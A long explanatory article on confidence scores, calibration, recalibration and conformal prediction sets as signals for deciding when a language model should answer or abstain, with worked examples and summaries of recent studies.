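# Prediction sets and confidence scores as signals for when a language model should answer or abstain

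## What decision do these uncertainty signals serve?

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by generating a continuation. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Anyone who wants to act on an answer, such as by sending it to a customer or entering it in a patient's record, therefore also needs an uncertainty signal, which is a measure of how far to rely on the answer. Two forms of signal are common, and one multiple-choice question can illustrate both.

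Suppose a language model is asked which of these metals has the highest melting point: (A) iron, (B) tungsten, (C) copper or (D) rhenium. The correct answer is tungsten, with rhenium a close second. The model gives A a probability of 0.03, B 0.62, C 0.02 and D 0.33. It could report "B, 0.62", which is an answer with a *confidence score*, a single number meant to give the probability that the answer is correct. Or it could report "{B, D}", which is a *prediction set*, a list of candidate answers built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as in 90% of cases.

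A *gate* is a rule for deciding from the uncertainty signal whether a system acts on an answer or holds it back. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe one for software agents in which the system acts on every answer whose score reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The tungsten answer passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A gate on prediction sets depends instead on how many answers the set contains. Usually the model may answer only when the set is a *singleton*, meaning it contains exactly one answer, so the system holds back when the set is {B, D}. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a looser version, in which the practitioner fixes a maximum size and the system rejects any set that is larger or empty. Giving no answer is called *abstention*, or usually *deferral* when the case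 then goes to a person or another system.

### When an answer is worth giving

Where the threshold belongs depends on what a mistake costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, let a wrong one cost c points, and let abstention earn nothing. If the answer has probability p of being correct, then answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c.

Answering beats abstaining when this amount is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > c, so the model should answer when

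p > c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 1/2 if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns (c = 1), and 9/10 if it loses nine times as many (c = 9). The tungsten answer, at 0.62, earns 0.24 points on average in the first case and loses 2.80 in the second, so the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second, even though its belief is the same.

The threshold for answering is slightly lower when the alternative is deferring to a person, because review takes time. If each deferral deducts r points, answering has the higher expected score when p > (c − r) / (1 + c). With c = 9 and r = 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85.

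The rule is much older than language models. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, trace the problem of classifiers that may abstain to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, the first on character recognition. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's result for two classes. The classifier should reject an observation whenever the probability of the more likely class falls below a threshold, which is determined by the relative losses assigned to error and rejection.

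Later authors often write the costs differently. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1. The classifier should then answer when the probability of being correct is above 0.8, the same threshold that c = 4 gives in the notation used here. The paper also points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A gate's score only has to fall on the right side of the threshold, which is a weaker requirement than getting the probability exactly right.

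Many benchmarks for language models effectively set c = 0 because they count correct answers and score an abstention the same as an error. The threshold for answering is then zero, and guessing never lowers the score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on this test, but it answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

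They propose writing the scoring rule into the question. They told four frontier models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how much credit an abstention would earn, at levels equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have scored higher.

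The models could have scored below zero because they misjudged their chances or because they failed to apply the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two in 12 versions of small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule.

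These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stakes. Still, the result is a good argument for using ordinary code outside the model to compare its confidence with the threshold. Raising the threshold in that code cannot make the model answer more often, but the code will still make poor decisions if the confidence scores are inaccurate.

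### Calibration and discrimination

Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability of being correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. A gate has to use an estimate, which can be good in one respect and bad in another.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being correct. Kalai and colleagues borrow the standard illustration, a weather forecaster: among the days with a 30% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 30%. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Each has a common summary number:

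- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups by score, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Zero is perfect.
- The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC, also AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

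Ten invented answers, seven correct and three wrong, show how much the two can differ. Each answer has three different scores. The last two columns give the points a gate earns if it treats each score as the probability that the answer is correct and applies the threshold c / (1 + c).

| Score | Values it assigns | ECE | AUC | Points at c = 1 | Points at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.7 to all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 0 |
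| Two-level | 1.0 to five correct answers; 0.4 to two correct and three wrong | 0 | 0.86 | 5 | 5 |
| Understated | 0.4 to the seven correct; 0.3 to the three wrong | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers rated 0.7 are correct, but it is useless for gating. It gives every answer the base rate (the overall share correct), so the gate lets through all ten answers or none. At c = 1 all ten pass, which is the same as having no gate, and at c = 9 none pass, which is the same as having no model. The two-level score also has an ECE of zero, but it picks out five answers that are safe to use.

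The understated score looks worst in the table but is the easiest to fix, because it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one even though its values are far too low. Anyone with a few labelled examples could move the threshold to 0.35, and the gate would then earn all 7 points under either penalty for wrong answers. The flat score can't be fixed this way, because it gives all ten answers 0.7 and changing that number would leave them tied.

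Alves and Vermeersch make the same separation with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability error measures miscalibration, resolution measures discrimination, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Uncertainty for the ten answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The flat score has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.21. The two-level score has a resolution of 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

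Like the flat score, a real score can have a low ECE and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch compared eight confidence scores on 10,705 answers from a model with 2 billion parameters, which was right 81% of the time. The model's ratings of its own answers had an ECE of 0.07, tied for the best of the eight, but their AUC was only 0.57, and no threshold on them selected a group of answers that was even 90% correct. A small classifier that read the model's internal state had a much worse ECE, 0.22, but its AUC was 0.88, and it could select 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy. A standard rescaling then cut its ECE to 0.006 without changing the ranking. These results come from one small model tested almost entirely on reading comprehension, so they can't settle which kind of score is best in general, but they suggest that ECE is a poor basis for choosing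 a score to decide when a model should answer.

If a confidence score only moderately separates correct answers from wrong ones, using it to cut errors sharply also discards many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUC of 0.71, about the average found in its literature review. Using that score to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers.

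Some of this loss would remain even with perfect probabilities. Gangrade and colleagues give an example with two classes, where an input x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and belongs to the first class with probability x. A classifier that knows x and always picks the likelier class errs on a quarter of the inputs. To keep errors to a share ε of all inputs, it can answer at most a share 2√ε of them, those with x closest to 0 or 1. For ε = 1%, that is 20%. A better rule for when to answer would not raise this limit, because the two classes are almost equally likely when x is near 1/2.

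### Two meanings of "coverage"

Gangrade and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of instances on which the classifier makes a prediction. Moon and Alves and Vermeersch use the word in the same way. In work on prediction sets, coverage instead means the probability that the set contains the true answer, as in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Conformal prediction, the main method for building such sets, keeps this probability at or above a chosen level on average over all test cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* uses both senses.

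*Set coverage* is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the correct answer. *Answer rate* is the share of questions the gate lets the model answer. They need separate names because one can rise while the other falls.

If a system lists all four options for every question, its set coverage is 100%, but its answer rate under a singleton gate is zero. If it lists only its top choice each time, its answer rate is 100% and its set coverage equals the model's plain accuracy. A claim of "90% coverage" could therefore mean that a system answers 90% of questions, with any accuracy, or that its sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, even if it rarely answers. Set coverage is also an average over all cases, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* warns that coverage can be far lower among cases selected for attention. A singleton gate selects cases in this way,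 so 90% set coverage does not mean that 90% of the singletons are correct.

### The stages of training

Both kinds of signal usually start from the model's own probabilities, which depend on how it was trained. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large collection of text, which produces a base model. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it to imitate example responses to instructions. *Preference training* uses human or AI judgements of which response is better. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a second model, the reward model, to those judgements and trains the language model to score well on it. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons directly. *Reinforcement learning on checkable correctness* rewards answers that a program can verify as correct,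 such as the result of a calculation or code that passes its tests. Developers differ in which of these stages they use and in what order. Some open projects publish a copy of the model after each stage, and Moon's 12 versions were such copies, three from each of four projects. *BaseCal* (2026) compared base models with their finished counterparts and found that the later stages can alter the confidence a model had after pretraining.

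## Which confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones?

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but an answer usually has several tokens, and the model could word it in many ways. As it writes, the model therefore doesn't compute the probability that the whole answer is correct. Developers estimate that probability in five main ways, which need different access to the model and vary widely in how much computation they take. The melting-point question, this time without answer options, can illustrate them.

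### How each score works

The *average token log-probability* comes from the generation itself. At each step the model gives a probability to the token it writes. The score averages the logarithms of these probabilities and converts the average back into a probability:

score = exp[(1/n) Σ log p(token i | question and earlier tokens)],

where n is the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, 0.71. Without the averaging, long answers would score low just because they multiply more numbers below 1. The score needs no further calls, but it does need token probabilities, which some providers withhold. It also measures how likely the wording is, so a model that hesitates between "tungsten" and "the metal tungsten" gets a lower score even though both are right.

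*Verbalized confidence* is a probability that the model states in words or digits. It can be obtained from any model that returns text. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), contains the question and the model's own answer, and the model rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Other prompts request the answer and the rating in one reply, which saves a call. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) also describes a version in which the model has to compare the alternatives, because it lists several candidate answers, plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1.

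*P(True)* also asks the model about its own answer. The model sees the question and the proposed answer and must reply "True" or "False", but the score is the token probability of "True" rather than the reply itself. Two answers that would both get the reply "True" can therefore have different scores, such as 0.97 and 0.55. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a variant for when token probabilities are unavailable, in which a developer asks many times and counts how often the model replies "True".

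*Sample agreement* comes from asking the same question several times, with a setting that makes the model choose its tokens partly at random. If seven of ten answers are tungsten, two are rhenium and one is molybdenum, the score for tungsten is 0.7. With free text, answers that mean the same thing have to count as one, so "tungsten" and "It's tungsten" belong together. *Semantic entropy* uses a second model to group answers by meaning and then measures how spread out the groups are:

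H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The ten answers above give 0.80 with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, point out that semantic entropy describes the question, not a particular answer. It would be 0.80 whether the system went on to answer tungsten or rhenium.

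A *trained probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at each token on the way to its next prediction. The probe that Alves and Vermeersch built reads 2,304 numbers at the last token of the answer. It rescales them to a common range (z), multiplies each by a learned weight (w), adds a constant (b) and converts the sum into a probability:

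score = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

They fitted the weights on 74,873 answers that a program had marked right or wrong, and left the language model unchanged. A probe can also run before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state just after the question, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and predicted whether the answer would be correct. Their probe, trained on trivia questions, did better than the models' stated confidence and worked on other sets of knowledge questions.

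| Score | Access needed | Extra model calls per answer | Labelled answers needed to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | Token probabilities | None | None |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | None or one | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One | None |
| Sample agreement, semantic entropy | Text | Usually 5 to 10 | None |
| Trained probe | Hidden states | At most one pass, with no text generated | Often thousands |

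All five need some labelled answers to set a threshold.

### What recalibration can repair

The Brier score's three parts show which faults in a score are easy to fix. To calculate them, sort n answers into groups with similar scores. Let group m have nₘ answers, an average score sₘ and a share correct aₘ, and let a be the share correct overall. Then

- reliability error = Σ (nₘ/n)(sₘ − aₘ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₘ/n)(aₘ − a)²
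- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

The earlier formula that combines them is exact when every answer in a group has the same score and approximate otherwise.

The values of the scores appear only in the reliability error. Resolution depends on which answers share a group, so changing the values without regrouping the answers does not change it. The understated score from the earlier example gave 0.4 to seven correct answers and 0.3 to three wrong ones. Its resolution is 0.21, the highest possible when 70% of answers are correct. Replacing 0.4 with 1 and 0.3 with 0 reduces both the reliability error and the Brier score from 0.279 to zero, while the resolution stays at 0.21.

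Recalibration methods make this kind of change using calibration data. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, k and b, in

new score = σ(k · log[p / (1 − p)] + b),

where p is the old score. If k is positive, the new score always rises with the old one. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, gives a short proof that no strictly increasing function can improve a gate. If g is such a function, then g(p) ≥ g(t) exactly when p ≥ t. Any threshold on the new scale therefore accepts the same answers as some threshold on the old scale, with the same answer rate and the same errors. The AUC doesn't change either.

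In an extreme case measured by Shen, Gemma 3 1B stated high confidence but answered only 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, for an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.030, but the AUC was 0.516, close to chance. The rescaled ratings matched the model's overall accuracy of about 25% but barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

*Isotonic regression*, another common method, fits a step function that never decreases. It can give different scores the same value, which leaves fewer possible thresholds for a gate. In Shen's 22 combinations of model and test, it reduced the average number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3. A developer needs further information, such as more samples or a probe, to separate answers that the original score ranked badly.

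### Eight scores on one small model

The study by Alves and Vermeersch shows how much this matters for a gate. They tested a compressed version of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Most of the test questions (98.5%) came from SQuAD, where the model finds a short answer in a passage. The other 164 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Three of the eight scores were a token log-probability, a verbalized confidence and the probe. A fourth came from a separate call in which the same model judged the answer. The fifth came from Laya, an open model built to return probabilities for questions such as whether an answer is correct. The other three came from classifiers that read only the text of the passage, question and answer. The comparison left out sampling because of its cost.

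The table gives results for six of the eight, with the random forest representing the three text classifiers. "Answer rate at 95%" is the largest share of answers that a gate could accept with 95% of the accepted answers correct. The last two columns give results on six other datasets, none of which was used to train the classifiers.

| Score | ECE | Resolution | AUC | Answer rate at 95% | AUC, other datasets | Answer rate at 95%, other datasets |
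|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% | 0.82 | 20.7% |
| Text classifier | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Token log-probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% | 0.68 | 0.0% |
| Separate judging call | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.0% |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.60 | 0.0% |

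The verbalized confidence took only eight values across all the answers, and nearly all answers shared one of them. Adjusting a threshold on it can therefore change the number of questions the model answers only in a few large steps. Its ECE was low because the scores stayed close to the model's overall accuracy.

Platt scaling lowered the probe's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the lowest of the eight, while the verbalized confidence stayed at 0.15. Before scaling, the probe did no better than giving every answer the base rate, because its reliability error of 0.07 cancelled out its resolution. Scaling cut that error to 0.0001. The probe had been too cautious, partly because its training gave extra weight to wrong answers. The training questions also listed only one accepted answer each, so the program marked some good answers wrong.

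AUC alone doesn't show how well a score works at a strict accuracy target, because it averages over the whole ranking, while a strict target uses only the top. The token log-probability and the text classifier both had an AUC of 0.80, and at a 90% accuracy target each let the model answer more than 70% of the questions. At 95%, their answer rates fell to 15% and 23% because both scores ranked some wrong answers near the top. The token score also depends on which tokens are averaged. When Alves and Vermeersch included everything the model wrote, such as formatting and an explanatory sentence, its AUC dropped from 0.80 to 0.64.

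When the probe's threshold was set so that 95% of the answers it let through were correct, 43% of the answers it held back were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would spend more of their time on real errors. When the researchers chose the threshold on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, the average answer rate was almost the same, at 61.9%. This result is empirical and has no formal guarantee, which would require the methods in later sections.

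The probe also had the highest AUC on each of the six other datasets, but its threshold transferred less well. At a threshold of 0.5, 88% of accepted answers were correct, down from 95%. The gate accepted 94% of the correct answers on one dataset and only 21% on another. The 20.7% answer rate in the table is a best case, because the researchers picked that threshold using the same answers they tested it on. The model was also less accurate on these datasets, at 65%, and the researchers can't separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of the change in the scores.

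All six datasets supply a passage with the question, so they don't show how well the probe works when the model answers from memory. TruthfulQA does test that, but the probe's AUC was 0.62 and the judging call's was 0.66, too close to rank with only 164 questions. The study comes from Egen AI, a consulting firm that employs both researchers and has not released the code. Results from a model this small are also weak evidence of how well a larger one can rate itself.

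### Larger models and other tasks

Verbalized confidence does better in many larger models. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Verbalized confidence had an AUC of 0.53 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.75 for GPT-4.1 and 0.79 for Grok 3. Token probability reached only 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 for Grok 3, although it had beaten verbalized confidence in the small Gemma model. It may have scored lower here partly because Tao and colleagues averaged it over the whole response, including the explanation, which lowered the token score in the Gemma study.

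Average AUC was higher when another model judged how confident the wording sounded, from words such as "probably". In small models, however, these judgments partly picked out replies that ignored the instructions, which were often wrong anyway.

A large or accurate model does not necessarily give useful confidence ratings. Shen found that Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, yet its ratings had an AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Useful ratings may be even harder to get on long tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran four models as agents for up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the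 step number.

Confidence scores also depend on how the model is asked for them. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models to express confidence as a number, a verbal label, or a choice between answering and passing. Rank correlations between the three formats were at most 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When asked for a number, the models gave 90 or higher 87% of the time.

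P(True) can avoid some of this crowding at the top of the scale. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that take images as well as text, and 81% of the usable verbalized confidence ratings were at the maximum. Verbalized confidence had an average AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for P(True). A sampling method that compares the meanings of ten answers performed best on 11 of the 12 models, although P(True) caught up on the largest ones.

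Sampling also did well in text-only tests. Tao and colleagues raised the AUC for Qwen3-32B from 0.69 with verbalized confidence to 0.82 by drawing ten extra answers. On 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals, resolution was 0.064 for sample agreement, 0.052 for a probe and 0.032 for verbalized confidence, even though verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE. This is a weaker test of probes than the Gemma study, because Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether the model's answers would agree, not whether they would be correct.

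Even so, sampling doesn't always work better than asking the model once for its confidence. Wang and Zhang compared 24 text-only methods on four models. With Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy from five samples had a higher AUC than a single confidence rating on all three open-ended datasets. With GPT-5-mini, the single rating had the higher AUC on two of the three, including one where it scored 0.83 and semantic entropy scored 0.75. Combining the two signals usually helped. Averaged over the four models and three datasets, the AUC was 0.72 for a single rating, 0.76 for semantic entropy and 0.81 for ratings averaged over five samples. When the model also had to spread its probability over several candidates, a single reply reached 0.77, about the same as semantic entropy with a fraction of the computation. Preference training can also weaken sampling by making the samples too similar, as a later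 section explains.

The probe's large lead on SQuAD also shrinks elsewhere. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 4 to 33 billion parameters that write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained classifiers on ten datasets and tested them on six others, including medical, legal and financial questions. The best classifier using hidden states had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.67 for one using the text of the reasoning and 0.60 for verbalized confidence. They left out sampling because generating several long chains of reasoning per question required too much computation.

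*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the best method for predicting how often a model would get a question right varied between models. Recalibrated verbalized confidence was best for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe was generally best for the other two models tested.

The ranking from the Gemma study therefore doesn't hold in general. Verbalized confidence is a poor choice for the small models tested, but in some stronger ones it can compete with scores that take more compute. A developer has to test the available scores on labelled questions from the intended task and compare what share of the questions each score lets the model answer at the required accuracy.

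Several of these scores can miss the same error. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sample agreement is perfect and semantic entropy is zero. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe also missed such errors in reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Raising the threshold helps little when a wrong answer scores as high as the right ones, so catching it will probably require evidence from outside the model, such as a reference document.

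## How is a prediction set built, and what does it guarantee?

Conformal prediction guarantees the average set coverage of its prediction sets, even when it starts from a poor confidence score, whereas the scores compared so far come with no guarantee. The usual version is *split conformal prediction*, named for the split between the model's training data and the calibration data.

### The algorithm by hand

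Suppose the model gives a probability to every possible answer, as it can on a multiple-choice question. The developer picks a tolerated miss rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% set coverage, and collects n calibration questions. There are three steps:

1. Score each calibration question by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its correct answer. A high score means that the model thought the correct answer unlikely.
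2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂.
3. For a new question, include every answer with a probability of at least τ = 1 − q̂, the *inclusion threshold*.

For example, take 19 calibration questions whose correct answers received these probabilities, from highest to lowest:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.76, 0.70, 0.64, 0.57, 0.49, 0.41, 0.33, 0.25, 0.08.

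The scores therefore run from 0.01 to 0.92. With α = 0.1 the position is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.75. So q̂ is 0.75 and τ is 0.25. Here are the sets for three new questions, one of them the melting-point question from the start:

| Question | Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Metal with the highest melting point | 0.03, 0.62, 0.02, 0.33 | {B, D} |
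| Largest planet | 0.91, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | {A} |
| Year of an obscure treaty | 0.24, 0.22, 0.31, 0.23 | {C} |

The treaty set contains only C, even though the model gives C a probability of just 0.31, because the other three answers have probabilities slightly below the 0.25 threshold.

A looser target makes the sets smaller. With α = 0.2, the position drops to 16 and τ rises to 0.41. The metal set becomes {B}, so a singleton gate would let answer B through, and the treaty set becomes empty because no answer reaches 0.41. A very strict target may require more calibration data than the developer has. If the position is larger than n, no calibration score can serve as q̂, and the set must include every answer. A target of 90% needs at least 9 calibration questions, and 99% needs at least 99.

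### Why the coverage holds

The proof needs one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to arrive in any order. Duchi (2025) gives the argument in a few lines in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*. The new question's score is still unknown, but if there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 calibration scores. The set misses the correct answer only if this score is above q̂, the 18th smallest calibration score, which puts it in 19th or 20th place. The probability of that is 2/20, or 0.1.

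For any n and α, the same reasoning gives a coverage of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage, since the set includes any answer whose score equals q̂. Without ties, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*. With plenty of calibration data, it is therefore very close to the target.

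The proof does not depend on how good the model is, but a weak model often gives the correct answer a low probability, which lowers τ and lengthens the sets. When Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed parts of their confidence score in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, the coverage hardly moved, but the average set size changed noticeably.

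### What the guarantee leaves out

We can infer little about any particular question from the 90% average. The planet set and the treaty set come from the same procedure, but they aren't equally trustworthy. Duchi recounts a result by Vladimir Vovk that rules out a general remedy. Suppose the inputs vary continuously, the answer is a number, and a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input, however the data are distributed. Then at almost every input, the method must return a set of infinite length at least 90% of the time.

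Coverage can also be much lower within a subgroup than overall. If 80 of 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard, covering all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones still gives 90% coverage overall. A developer who knows the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately, but then every group needs enough calibration data.

For a gate that answers only when the prediction set is a singleton, the accuracy of the singletons matters most. Suppose 40 out of 100 questions get singletons, and 10 of those are wrong. The other 60 get longer sets that all contain the correct answer. Overall coverage is 90%, but the gate would be wrong on a quarter of the questions it answers. The next section looks at when that error rate can be bounded.

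Choosing from the data when to stop can lower coverage. Suppose a system rewords the question and tries again whenever the set has more than one answer, and each attempt independently has the chances just given. Each attempt on its own has 90% coverage. But the system always ends on a singleton, and 10 in 40 of those are wrong, so the sets it uses have only 75% coverage. The proof no longer applies because each calibration question got one attempt, while the new question got as many as it needed. Running the calibration questions through the same stopping rule fixes this, because the calibration then measures the whole procedure.

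The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, so once the threshold is fixed, its true coverage may be above or below 90%. Shahrokhi and colleagues point out that this true coverage follows a Beta distribution that depends only on n and α. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, there is an 8% chance that it is below 80%. More calibration data quickly reduces this risk. Duchi shows that the chance of falling more than γ below the target is at most exp(−2nγ²), so with 1,000 calibration questions, the chance of a true coverage below 85% is under 0.7%. These results assume that the model and the kind of question stay the same after calibration.

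### Fixed and adaptive rules

The algorithm above applies the same probability threshold to every question. *Adaptive prediction sets* instead add answers in order of probability until their cumulative probability passes a calibrated level. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, describes a simple version in which the score of a calibration question is the total probability of the answers ranked above the correct one:

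s = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ₋₁,

where the correct answer is in k-th place. If the correct answer comes first, s is zero. The calibration step is the same as before, and a new question's set includes each answer for which the total ranked above it is at most q̂.

In the worked example, suppose the model gave a probability of 0.70 to a single wrong answer on the calibration question whose correct answer got 0.25. On the question whose correct answer got 0.08, suppose the answers ranked above it had a total probability of 0.88. The other 17 correct answers each have a probability of at least 0.33, so none of their scores can exceed 0.67. The 18th smallest score is therefore 0.70. The table compares the two rules and gives the total probability the model assigns to each set.

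| Question | Fixed rule | Total | Adaptive rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | {B, D} | 0.95 | {B, D} | 0.95 |
| Planet | {A} | 0.91 | {A} | 0.91 |
| Treaty | {C} | 0.31 | {A, C, D} | 0.78 |

The rules differ only on the treaty question, where the model is close to guessing. The fixed rule gives one answer and the adaptive rule gives three, so a system that answers only when the set contains a single answer would respond under the fixed rule and abstain under the adaptive rule. If the model's probabilities were accurate, each adaptive set would contain the correct answer with a probability above 0.70, whereas the fixed rule's sets could rarely contain the correct answer on some questions and make up for it by containing it more often on others. This version of the adaptive rule also never returns an empty set, because no answer ranks above the top one, so the top answer is always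 included.

The fixed rule tends to give smaller sets. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, cite the classic result that thresholding accurate probabilities gives the smallest average set for a given coverage. The adaptive rule can produce large sets when there are many possible answers, since it may have to include many unlikely ones to reach its total. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, applied the adaptive rule to next-token prediction in Gemma 2B, a small open model with 256,000 tokens to choose from. At 91.2% coverage, the sets averaged 847 tokens. Removing the 78% of the vocabulary that the model almost never used cut the average to 142, and also sharpening the probabilities cut it to 4.3.

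Those shorter sets are somewhat suspect. When Kotla and Kotla sharpened the probabilities without removing any tokens, coverage fell to 76.4% against a target of 90%. With their 3,000 calibration examples, a correct procedure would almost never miss the target by that much, so the implementation probably contains a mistake.

### Sets for free text

Neither rule works directly when the model writes its own answer, because nobody can list every possible text and look up its probability. A system can only draw samples and hope that a correct answer is among them. If each sample were correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of samples needed to keep the chance of missing at or below ε would be

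⌈log ε / log(1 − p)⌉.

For p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, that is 7. In practice p is unknown and varies from question to question, so the system needs a rule for when to stop.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set one sample at a time, using three thresholds. The system discards a sample if the model gives it too low a likelihood or if its wording is too close to an answer already in the set. It then computes a confidence for the whole set, such as the highest likelihood of any answer in it, and stops sampling when that confidence is high enough or after 20 samples.

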